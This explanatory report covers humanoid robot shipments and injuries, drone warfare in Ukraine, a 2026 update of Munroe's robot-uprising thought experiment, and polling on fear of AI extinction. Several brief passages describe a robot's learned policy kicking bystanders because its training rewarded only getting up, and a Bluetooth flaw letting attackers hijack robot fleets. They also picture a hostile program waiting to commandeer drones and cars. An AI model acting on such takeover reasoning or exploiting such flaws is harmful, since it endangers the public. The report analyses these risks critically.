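Factories now produce humanoid robots in large numbers. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that companies shipped over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. That fits *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26* (Yu, 2026), which gives a total of more than 22,000 for the first half of the year. China shipped 14,400 in 2025, about 80% of the world's total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The world total for 2025 was therefore around 18,000, less than half the number shipped in the first nine months of 2026.

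Shipped robots don't necessarily do useful work. Counterpoint found that growth came mainly from services such as shops, amusement parks and public transport, where robots greet or guide visitors. AgiBot, the largest maker, expected to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong amusement parks by the end of the year. Many of Unitree's robots go to schools and researchers. Galbot, a smaller maker, and the Chinese delivery company Meituan have moved their joint pharmacy robot project from trials to daily operation, but use in factories and warehouses was still mostly experimental.

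There is little evidence of how reliable humanoid robots are over months, and most of it comes from their makers. In November 2025 Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina over about 11 months. They had run for roughly 1,250 hours, which is not long for industrial machinery, and had done one repetitive job in a place that people had arranged for them. The part that failed most often was the forearm, which had also caused problems for the WPI-CMU team's Atlas in 2015.

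Unfamiliar homes are harder for robots. One of Brooks's readers, a 72-year-old man, wrote that his small wheeled robot gets into trouble and needs his help almost every week. When the company 1X began taking orders for a home humanoid in October 2025, it planned to have remote operators guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. Such a robot is partly teleoperated, even if it looks independent in an advertisement.

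Batteries remain a limit too. Unitree says its small G1 humanoid runs for about two hours on a charge. Another Chinese maker, UBTECH, has shown a robot that changes its own battery in about three minutes. That solves the problem inside a factory, but the robot still needs charged batteries and a supply of electricity to charge them.

### How a fragile robot can hurt people

A robot can injure someone precisely because it falls. When a body of mass *m* drops through a height *h*, it releases energy *E* = *mgh*, where *g* is 9.81 m/s². A small humanoid of 35 kg whose centre of mass drops by 0.6 m releases

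35 × 9.81 × 0.6 ≈ 206 joules,

about as much as a 5 kg dumbbell that falls from a little over four metres. A full-size robot of 70 kg whose centre of mass drops by 0.9 m releases about 620 joules. Only part of this energy would go into a person standing nearby, and the injury would depend on where the robot hit and how hard its surface was. But the margin is small. Guidance that ISO published in 2016 for robot arms working beside people put the onset of pain from a blow to the chest or belly at roughly 2 joules.

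Brooks warns that people who feel safe around small humanoids shouldn't assume that large ones will be as safe. If an engineer doubles every length in a robot, its mass is multiplied by eight (2³), and so is the energy it needs to make the same movements. The energy of a fall is multiplied by 16 (2⁴), because the taller robot also falls farther. In practice, large humanoids are slimmer than this scaling implies. The 35 kg robot would weigh 118 kg if it were 50% taller with the same proportions, but many full-size models weigh around 70 kg.

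Brooks points out that a walking robot's legs are also dangerous when it falls. Today's walking robots balance by driving their legs with powerful motors. While the feet are on the ground, the robot can shed extra energy over the next few steps. If it falls, the legs keep that energy and may whip through the air until they hit something. He advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot.

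Small robots also caused injuries in 2026. Three reports drew wide attention, and all involved or pictured Unitree's G1, which weighs about 32 kg.

- In February, a G1 lost its balance at a show in China and fell. A man who seems to have been its operator rushed to hold it, and it kicked him in the nose as it thrashed about. Kenh14's *Robot hình người của Trung Quốc mất kiểm soát* cites an explanation by Eren Chen, who says he works for a rival company. He thought reinforcement learning had trained the robot to do whatever it took to get up.
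- In June, a G1 in a clown wig kicked a child in the stomach during a performance in Xinjiang. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that the child collapsed but wasn't seriously hurt.
- In September, an engineer in China took a flurry of kicks and punches from a robot, according to Filankembo (2026), in *Un robot devient fou et se déchaîne (encore) sur un humain*. The headline says that the robot went mad.

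Chen's explanation of the first accident is plausible, although he had no inside knowledge of Unitree's software. If the training score rewards getting up quickly and doesn't penalize hitting a bystander, nothing in the training teaches the network to keep the robot's legs still when someone comes close. This is a small example of the problem Norbert Wiener described in 1960, in which a machine does what its makers specified even when they wanted something else.

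In June, a Unitree G1 performing a spin kick as part of a routine kicked a child who was standing too close. Unitree lists the torque of the G1's joints at over 100 newton-metres. A motor applying 100 newton-metres through a quarter turn could put up to 157 joules into a leg (100 × π/2).

People online compared the incident to the start of a robot uprising. Mario Nawfal, a commentator on X, wrote, "We're officially one software update away from Terminator," and others joked about the first casualty of a coming war. Ta Nea's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026) quotes users who complained that the robot had broken Asimov's First Law. The Indian Express (2026) reported that viewers were struck by the robot's balance, since it stayed upright after the kick and carried on. After ten years in which the usual joke was that robots fall over, people found this alarming.

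The robot kicked the child because it failed to notice him or take him into account, and better software would have stopped it. Nawfal's joke is therefore wrong about what software would have to add. To behave like a Terminator, the robot would need a goal that involved hurting people, the ability to find them, and enough battery life to keep looking. Software updates are a real danger in another way. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer and colleagues had used almost the same phrase as Nawfal to warn that someone could hijack a whole fleet of robots. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of several Unitree models, including the G1. An attacker within radio range could use it to take full control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby.

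Unitree also provided the clearest case of a robot that is fragile but still strong enough to injure someone nearby. On 21 October 2026 it unveiled the H2-X, a robot for security and rescue work. The company's video showed it kicking in a car door, lifting the front of a vehicle and flipping off a platform about four metres high. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that the robot lost part of a leg the next day in a failed flip during a kung fu demonstration.

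### Safety standards for machines that can fall

Most industrial robots have a simple safety measure, an emergency stop that cuts the power if something goes wrong. This stops a robot arm, but a walking robot that loses power collapses, possibly onto the person the emergency stop was supposed to protect.

Older standards didn't cover robots that have to balance as they move around. According to BSI, the British standards body, the rules for industrial robots leave out the risks of moving around, while the rules for driverless trucks exclude machines that have to balance. ISO is now drafting a standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. Novanta, a supplier taking part in the work, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that it began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication in about 2028.

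The draft would have done little to protect the child in Xinjiang, because it applies to workplaces that keep the public out and excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. A separate ISO standard covers personal care robots, and ISO is revising it after 12 years. But IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee's complaint that the revision sets no limits and proposes no test methods. China has moved faster, and the trade website Robot Today describes it as the only country with a complete national standard for humanoids. The site also notes that regulators everywhere now treat cybersecurity as part of physical safety.

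Manufacturers have begun to design humanoids to be safer around people. In September 2026 Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid that moves away, stops or sits down when it detects people. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) compares this to cowering, but sitting down is sensible because it leaves the robot much less height to fall from. Agility's customers include Amazon and Toyota. The evidence for the new system so far is the company's description and a promotional video.

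### Armed drones

The robots that have killed the most people this decade are small drones, which are far flimsier than any humanoid. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies came to rely on quadcopters (drones with four propellers) that carry a kilogram or two of explosive. Soldiers call them FPV ("first-person view") drones because the pilot wears goggles that show the picture from the drone's camera. A basic one costs around $500, and most fly only once because they explode on impact.

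Ukraine's defence ministry said it had bought more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made more than 1.5 million drones of all kinds in 2024. Governments at war have reasons to exaggerate such figures, but independent observers also describe drone use on a scale no army had reached before.

Losses are just as large. In 2023 analysts at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. In February 2025 two of them, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, reported that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their target, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. Jamming cut the radio link, or the drone broke. Many that did hit an armoured vehicle failed to destroy it.

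According to the same RUSI report, small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed, although by the standards of the fragility argument they are too unreliable to be a threat. Sending several drones compensates for their unreliability. If 70% of drones fail, and the failures are independent, the chance that all of ten drones fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Ten drones cost about $5,000, compared with millions for a tank.

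The failures are not fully independent. One jammer can stop every drone on the same frequency, so an eleventh drone may be no more use than the first ten. Paul Scharre correctly predicted that armies would develop such defences when he criticised the film *Slaughterbots*. Attackers have since responded, and both sides now fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, often 10 to 20 kilometres long, which radio jammers cannot affect.

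Estimates of drone casualties vary in quality. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament who works on defence, told the *New York Times* in March 2025 that drones caused about 70% of Russian and Ukrainian casualties. He had access to military information, but neither army publishes the figures needed to check his estimate. The United Nations' human rights monitors count civilian casualties case by case. By the end of April 2025 they had confirmed that short-range drones had killed 395 civilians and injured 2,635, and they expect the true numbers to be higher.

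People controlled nearly all of these attacks. A pilot usually flies an FPV drone until it hits, and other soldiers have to carry it forward, charge it and attach the explosive. With some newer models, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, even if the signal drops. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, wrote in 2025 that this could raise the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. She found that Ukraine had bought only about 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, under 1% of the drones it bought that year.

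With terminal guidance, a person chooses the target and the machine steers itself there. Letting software choose the target as well would be a much bigger step, though the technical gap is smaller than it sounds, since a program that can follow a truck can usually also recognise one. Armies hold back from using such software partly because it might attack their own troops or civilians.

A machine needs little range or sturdiness if it starts near its target. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service used 117 small drones to attack several Russian air bases, one of them thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. Agents had hidden the drones in wooden cabins on lorries, whose drivers reportedly didn't know what they were carrying. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and around ten of those destroyed. People planned the attack for a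 year and a half and flew the drones remotely, so it was not a machine rebellion, and it was misuse only from Russia's point of view. But the drivers' reported role matches one the Future of Life Institute imagined for people helping an AI, in which they provide transport without knowing its purpose.

The war in Ukraine therefore refutes the third premise in its general form. Unreliable machines can supply a great deal of force if they are cheap and numerous. Drones have stopped columns of vehicles and made strips of land too dangerous to cross, and in July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots without any infantry present. But the war has so far supported the premise that this force depends on people. Armies still need soldiers to hold a town, and a drone unit without its crews would run out of charged batteries within hours.

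### The machines of 2012, counted again

In 2012, Randall Munroe imagined every existing machine turning on people at once, attacking blindly and never improving. The same thought experiment gives a different answer with the machines of 2026.

| Machines | In 2012 | In 2026 | What still limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | A few prototypes that couldn't get out of the laboratory | Tens of thousands, the fastest of them quicker than any runner | Hands, battery life, small numbers |
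| Factory and warehouse robots | Mostly arms fixed to the floor | More than 4 million arms, still fixed, and large fleets on wheels | They can't leave their buildings |
| Drones | Military aircraft, mostly in hangars | Millions of small armed drones a year | Short flights, and crews who charge and arm them |
| Cars | Blind without a driver | Many that can see and steer, and a few thousand that need no driver | Drivers, fuel or charge, remote staff |
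| Phones and computers | Could run up bills | Can run AI agents that break into other computers | Electricity, cooling and spare parts |
| Nuclear weapons | People in the chain of command | People in the chain of command | Human decisions, which false information could mislead |

Humanoids would still be a minor threat. Makers shipped about 18,000 in 2025 and 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. If all 56,000 still worked, there would be one for roughly every 145,000 people on Earth. Many are in amusement parks and laboratories, and a G1 that got out would run for about two hours. Someone could wait in a locked room until it stopped, though the old advice to shut the door is less safe against a machine like the H2-X.

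If the machines attacked blindly, as Munroe assumes, most of the drones would be harmless. A quadcopter in a crate, with its battery disconnected and its explosive in another box, can't do anything. The drones already in the air would be deadly for perhaps 20 minutes. The danger would come from a program or person able to wait until crews had prepared the drones and then give different orders.

Among machines that ordinary people own, cars have changed the most. Munroe's 2012 argument could rely on the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, and on the parking brake. Most new cars now have an electric motor that helps steer, and in cars with lane-keeping, a computer can control it. Manufacturers limit the motor's force so that the driver can overpower it, but software usually sets that limit. Tesla's Cybertruck has no mechanical steering link, and many car models now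 have a button instead of a hand lever for the parking brake.

Munroe's estimate is easy to bring up to date. Americans now drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. At 30 miles an hour, that puts an average of

3,300,000,000,000 ÷ 30 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 12.6 million

cars on the road at any moment. Nobody has a reliable count of how many would let a computer overpower the driver. If a third of them did, that would be 4.2 million cars. If one in a hundred of those killed somebody, about 42,000 people would die, slightly more than die on American roads in a typical year. If one in ten did, the number would be 420,000. This would be a catastrophe, but the cars would soon crash into each other or run out of road, and most people in the country would survive it.

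A real attack could reach many cars of one kind, but not every car, because attackers would have to get into each maker's systems separately. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep from miles away through its mobile connection. They cut the engine while a journalist was driving on a motorway, and could disable the brakes at low speed. The maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Cars with the same software can all have the same fault, whereas the robots that broke in 2015 usually had different ones.

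Munroe thought that parked cars would do little because they couldn't see, but driverless taxis can. The largest American operator, Waymo, had about 2,500 of them in late 2025, and they drive through city traffic with nobody in the driver's seat. Brooks notes, however, that every driverless service so far has had people who watch the cars remotely and occasionally send them instructions. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but so many of them sent confirmation requests to remote staff that the requests piled up, and cars blocked junctions until the company suspended the service. A hostile program wouldn't wait for confirmation, but it would lose the people who come out to free a car when it gets stuck.

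## Public opinion since ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In September 2026, 73% were concerned that it could threaten human survival, but in a poll two weeks later 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Three pollsters asked three different questions, so these figures almost certainly don't show a real rise and collapse in concern.

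### The polls side by side

YouGov (2023) questioned 20,810 people and found that 46% were concerned. It has repeated the question since, and 43% were concerned that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% for the end of 2024, and YouGov (2025) reported 37% for March 2025 and 43% for June. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares liberals with conservatives in September 2026.

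YouGov has also asked two related questions that aren't part of this series. In August 2025, it asked people to choose the most likely causes of extinction from a list, and in early 2026 it asked about the danger from technology in general.

Other pollsters used their own wording in 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll of registered voters conducted by the magazine The Argument. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a poll for Politico by the London firm Public First. The 73% figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 33% figure comes from an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

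| Date | Pollster | US sample | Question (exact words in quotation marks) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 adults | Level of concern over "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" | 46% very or somewhat |
| Nov 2023 | YouGov | 1,989 adults | Same | 43% |
| Nov–Dec 2024 | YouGov | 1,110 adults | Same | 36% |
| Mar 2025 | YouGov | Adults | Same | 37% |
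| Jun 2025 | YouGov | 1,112 adult citizens | Same | 43% |
| Aug 2025 | YouGov | 1,128 adult citizens | Up to three things "most likely to cause human extinction" | 16% chose "Robots / artificial intelligence" |
| Feb–Mar 2026 | YouGov | 2,177 adult citizens | How concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat |
| May–Jun 2026 | The Argument | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
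| Sep 2026 | YouGov | Liberals and conservatives | How concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| Sep 2026 | Public First for Politico | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| Sep 2026 | Quinnipiac | Adults, by phone | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 73% very or somewhat |
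| Oct 2026 | Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post | 2,545 adults | How great the risk is that the growth of AI will lead to human extinction | 33% high |

### Why the results run from 27% to 73%

A woman who puts the chance that AI will end humanity at 20% could tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, Public First that the risk is moderate, and The Argument that extinction isn't likely, all without contradicting herself. The first two polls would count her among the worried, but the third would not. If Ipsos asked her whether the risk was high, she could reasonably answer either way.

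Quinnipiac's question is also the easiest to agree with. It is about systems that "could potentially threaten" human survival. Both "could" and "potentially" weaken the claim, and something can threaten survival without ending it. YouGov's question is also only about a possibility, but the possibility is that AI will end the human race.

Much of the remaining gap comes from how pollsters and journalists combine answers. Quinnipiac's 73% consists of 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Politico's 63% consists of 17% who thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Politico's results would equally support a headline that 63% of Americans did not see more than a moderate risk. Without the milder answers, Quinnipiac's figure is 38% and Politico's is 37%, close to the 33% who told Ipsos that the risk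 was high. This agreement depends on the cutoff, since counting only "almost certain" would give 17%. But it suggests that roughly a third of Americans were seriously worried in the autumn of 2026, and that another quarter to a third were uneasy.

The figure drops further when people have to compare AI with other dangers. In June 2025, 43% were concerned about AI ending the human race. Two months later, when YouGov let people choose up to three likely causes of extinction, only 16% chose robots or AI. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). People concerned about more than three dangers had to leave some out.

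Critics pointed out that YouGov's first poll asked about extinction after questions about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a proposed pause in AI development, one of which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". A few days later, YouGov questioned another 1,000 people. This time it moved the pause question to the end, listed AI beside eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say that AI could never end humanity. Only 10% said so, and 46% were again very or somewhat concerned. The earlier questions therefore probably had not inflated the result.

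The same test shows how easily people say they are concerned. Two-thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, 25% about an alien invasion, and one in ten about all nine causes. Yet when YouGov asked about the end of humanity in general, before naming any cause, only 43% were concerned. Anyone who fears that one of these causes will end humanity has a reason to fear the end of humanity, so the general figure should have been at least as high as the highest figure for a single cause. Naming a danger seems to make people more concerned about it.

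People use the word "likely" loosely too. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) covers a YouGov survey for Yahoo, in which 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Many respondents probably judged each statement separately and called it "somewhat likely" if it didn't sound absurd, though a person could consistently believe both, since a machine wouldn't have to be cleverer than people to destroy them.

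Sampling explains less of the spread. YouGov recruits volunteers, whereas Quinnipiac phones random numbers and Ipsos recruits its panel at random. But Quinnipiac's 73% and Ipsos's 33%, both from probability samples, differ by 40 points. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five probability-sample surveys of general attitudes to AI. All five found more negative than positive views, but the positive share varied greatly. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Ipsos made people choose whether AI was good or bad for society, and 42% chose good.

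News events may have raised the September 2026 figures. Public First began its interviews on 13 September, just after an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned, warning that AI might wipe out humanity, and while the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But Ipsos asked a stricter question a month later and got a much lower figure.

### Which changes are real

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out that most surveys on AI capture a single moment, and that long-run data with comparable questions is rare.

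Pew Research Center has the best long series on public concern about AI. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Pew drew both samples from the same randomly recruited panel and offered the same answers, though the 2021 question began with a short definition of AI that Pew later dropped. The 15-point rise is too large to be due to chance. Among people over 30, most of the rise happened in the first two years. Among adults under 30, concern has kept rising, and in June 2026 it passed half for the first time, reaching 55%. The question doesn't mention extinction, so the trend is in general unease about AI.

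In YouGov's polls, concern that AI could cause human extinction fell by 10 points between April 2023 and the end of 2024. If the samples behaved like random ones, chance could account for only about 4 points, so the fall seems to have been real. Perhaps concern fell because the spring 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development was no longer news. The 6-point rise between March and June 2025 is less certain, since chance alone could produce a change of about 5 points between samples of that size. But the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% to 47% over a similar period, which makes a real increase in worry more believable.

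Between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose mostly among liberals. The share of liberals who were concerned went from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults, a 19-point rise among them adds nearly 5 points to the national figure.

Other polls from that autumn also show more worry among Democrats. In the Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. President Trump had called the warnings a hoax, and his supporters may have followed his lead. But according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% of Trump voters and the same share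 of Harris voters thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Harris voters were more likely to choose the next answer, a significant risk (26% to 17%).

General opinion of AI hardly changed during 2026, even though the year's news was dramatic:

- The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years. In February and March 42% expected it to be negative, and in June and July 39% did. Most people answered both times. The fall was within the margin of error, and the interviews ended before most of the news about the summer's AI agents.
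- Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in March and 53% in September.
- An Ipsos series for Reuters found that 36% thought AI was having a negative effect on society in August and 39% in September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* calls this the highest share since the series began in March. But with samples of around 1,300, chance could produce a difference of nearly 4 points.

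The Argument's 27% in June and Politico's 63% in September don't establish a rise, because The Argument asked what is likely and Politico asked what is at least a moderate risk. YouGov's figure of 41% from early 2026 isn't part of its series, since respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

### What people fear now

When Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would do harm. Respondents who feared both had to pick one, so the 33% leaves out some people who also fear that machines will act on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that, when people could say they worried about both, most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, and even more worried about people using it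 for harm.

The Ipsos poll asked about particular dangers. The share who saw a high risk was

- 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems
- 65% for the loss of many jobs
- 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI
- 54% for growing economic inequality
- 33% for human extinction.

All of these dangers could arise without robots, although robots could add to the job losses. Nearly twice as many people saw a high risk of losing the ability to decide without AI as saw a high risk of extinction. That loss resembles what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls passive loss of control.

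The Chapman survey seems to support the idea that fear has moved from robots to software. Its 2015 questions covered robots as well as AI, and the average level of fear was low. In 2026, fears about AI were among its ten most common fears for the first time. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and a world war, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. AI replacing people at work and AI harming personal relationships ranked lower, in the top 25. David Brancaccio, who covered the survey for Marketplace, said that people were less worried about a robot stealing their job than about what AI might do to whole systems.

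The Chapman interviews took place in the spring, so the summer's agent incidents can't explain the result. But a ranking depends on which fears the researchers included. AI could move up because Chapman added questions about politics and the economy, even if people were just as afraid of robots as before.

In July 2026, YouGov surveyed Americans about robots for Breakwater Strategy, an advisory firm. Semafor's *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs* reports that respondents expected robots to start taking people's jobs within five years, but not their own. Most were comfortable with robots in a grocery shop's stock room or loading dock, where customers wouldn't see them, but only 39% were comfortable with them at the self-checkout. Steve Weber, a partner at Breakwater, said that robotics still seemed "a little bit distant" to people.

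Pew had found much the same about automation in 2017. Breakwater's result fits the idea that software now feels more immediate than robots do, although a video of a humanoid kicking a child had spread widely only weeks before. But it doesn't show that fear of robots has declined, because Breakwater asked where people would accept robots and how robots would affect jobs, not whether they would take over. YouGov's question about causes of extinction doesn't show this either, because it offered "Robots / artificial intelligence" as a single answer.

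A randomised comparison would answer this question better than any of these surveys. Researchers could ask half of a sample how much they fear robots taking over and the other half how much they fear AI taking over, then repeat the experiment every few years. Zhang and Dafoe varied the wording this way in a 2018 experiment, but they asked about careful management rather than fear. Until someone runs such an experiment on fear of takeover, the evidence supports the narrower claim that Americans' main fears about AI in 2026 concerned what software and its users might do.

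Using AI affects different fears in different ways. In April 2023, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But Chapman found in 2026 that heavy users worried less about AI, and in the Annenberg survey that summer 29% of heavy users expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of non-users. Perhaps using AI persuades people both that it is useful and that it might become dangerously capable. The 2023 result may also reflect age. Frequent users were probably younger than average then, and in the 2023 poll 60% of people under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those over 65.

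### Outside the United States

Politico's poll also covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with over 2,000 people in each country. According to Irtafax, a Ukrainian-language news site, between 55% and 65% of people in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while between 22% and 33% thought the risk was very low or absent. An average of 12% thought the destruction of humanity was almost certain. The American figure was 17%, so the other five countries must have averaged about 11%, but general unease was about as common there as in the United States.

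Views on whether to pause AI development were also similar across countries. In each country, 45% to 51% agreed that AI was already good enough and that companies should pause work on more powerful systems, while 31% to 40% wanted the work to continue.

In Britain, researchers at King's College London found that 41% of the public were afraid of AI and 48% would rather avoid it. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* shows that this fear centred on jobs, as it had in surveys of the 2010s. Of the public, 57% expected widespread unemployment, and one in five thought AI would lead to civil unrest. Students were more hopeful, with 43% calling AI positive for humanity compared with 24% of the general public. In America, the young had become as worried as their elders, but the two findings aren't directly comparable because students and young people are different groups and the surveys asked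 different questions. In September 2026 YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its findings to the same series of warnings that Americans had been hearing.

Opinion differs outside the West. Pew asked its question about concern and excitement in 25 countries in spring 2025. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. The low South Korean figure matches the 2019 survey by Kelley and colleagues. Politico's six countries are all wealthy Western democracies, so their agreement doesn't show that the whole world shares their fear.

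### Why so few people vote on it

In The Argument's poll of May and June 2026, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of the two issues that mattered most to them. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and included AI, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Rounding makes this figure uncertain by a few points, but it is close to the 6% among all voters, so expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters treated AI as a priority.

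Careless answers probably raised the 27% somewhat, but people's views of AI are not simply random. Annenberg asked the same people twice about the future effect of AI, about four months apart, and found a correlation of 0.64 between their answers, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers. So most of those who were gloomy in the spring were still gloomy in the summer.

Jain offers a better explanation, that the danger seems theoretical to people until they see it in their own lives. He points out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers had already seen the most AI. Trippenbach and colleagues' tests of campaign messages also suggest this.

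The way pollsters ask about priorities also matters. Voters who can pick only two issues have to leave out nearly everything, and prices or health care affect their households this month. Americans choose nuclear war more often than any other cause of extinction, yet few name nuclear weapons as their top issue either. Ranking AI low therefore doesn't show that people consider it harmless. They may think that politicians can't do much about it, or that the two parties don't differ enough for their vote to matter.

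Support for action was already high before 2026. In April 2023, YouGov asked about a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development, using three versions of the question. Between 57% and 61% supported the pause, whether or not the question included arguments for or against it. The September 2026 polls found similar support. In the Reuters poll, 55% said a slowdown would be good and 13% said it would be bad. Quinnipiac found that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. These figures are so much higher than the 6% because respondents can say yes to such a question without giving anything up.

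By 20 September 2026, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The polls don't show whether AI also became a higher political priority. The Argument asked about the top two issues, but it finished its interviews on 3 June, before the summer's incidents, so a pollster would have to repeat the question to find out. The growing gap between liberals and conservatives on AI could make it matter more in elections, because candidates would have something to disagree about.

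Opinion moved fastest on data centres near people's homes. The Annenberg survey found that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and summer 2026, while expectations of AI's effect on the country stayed flat. The Straits Times reported that noise from the buildings had angered neighbours and put pressure on politicians before the November elections. Data centres need planning permission, so local voters can influence whether they are built.
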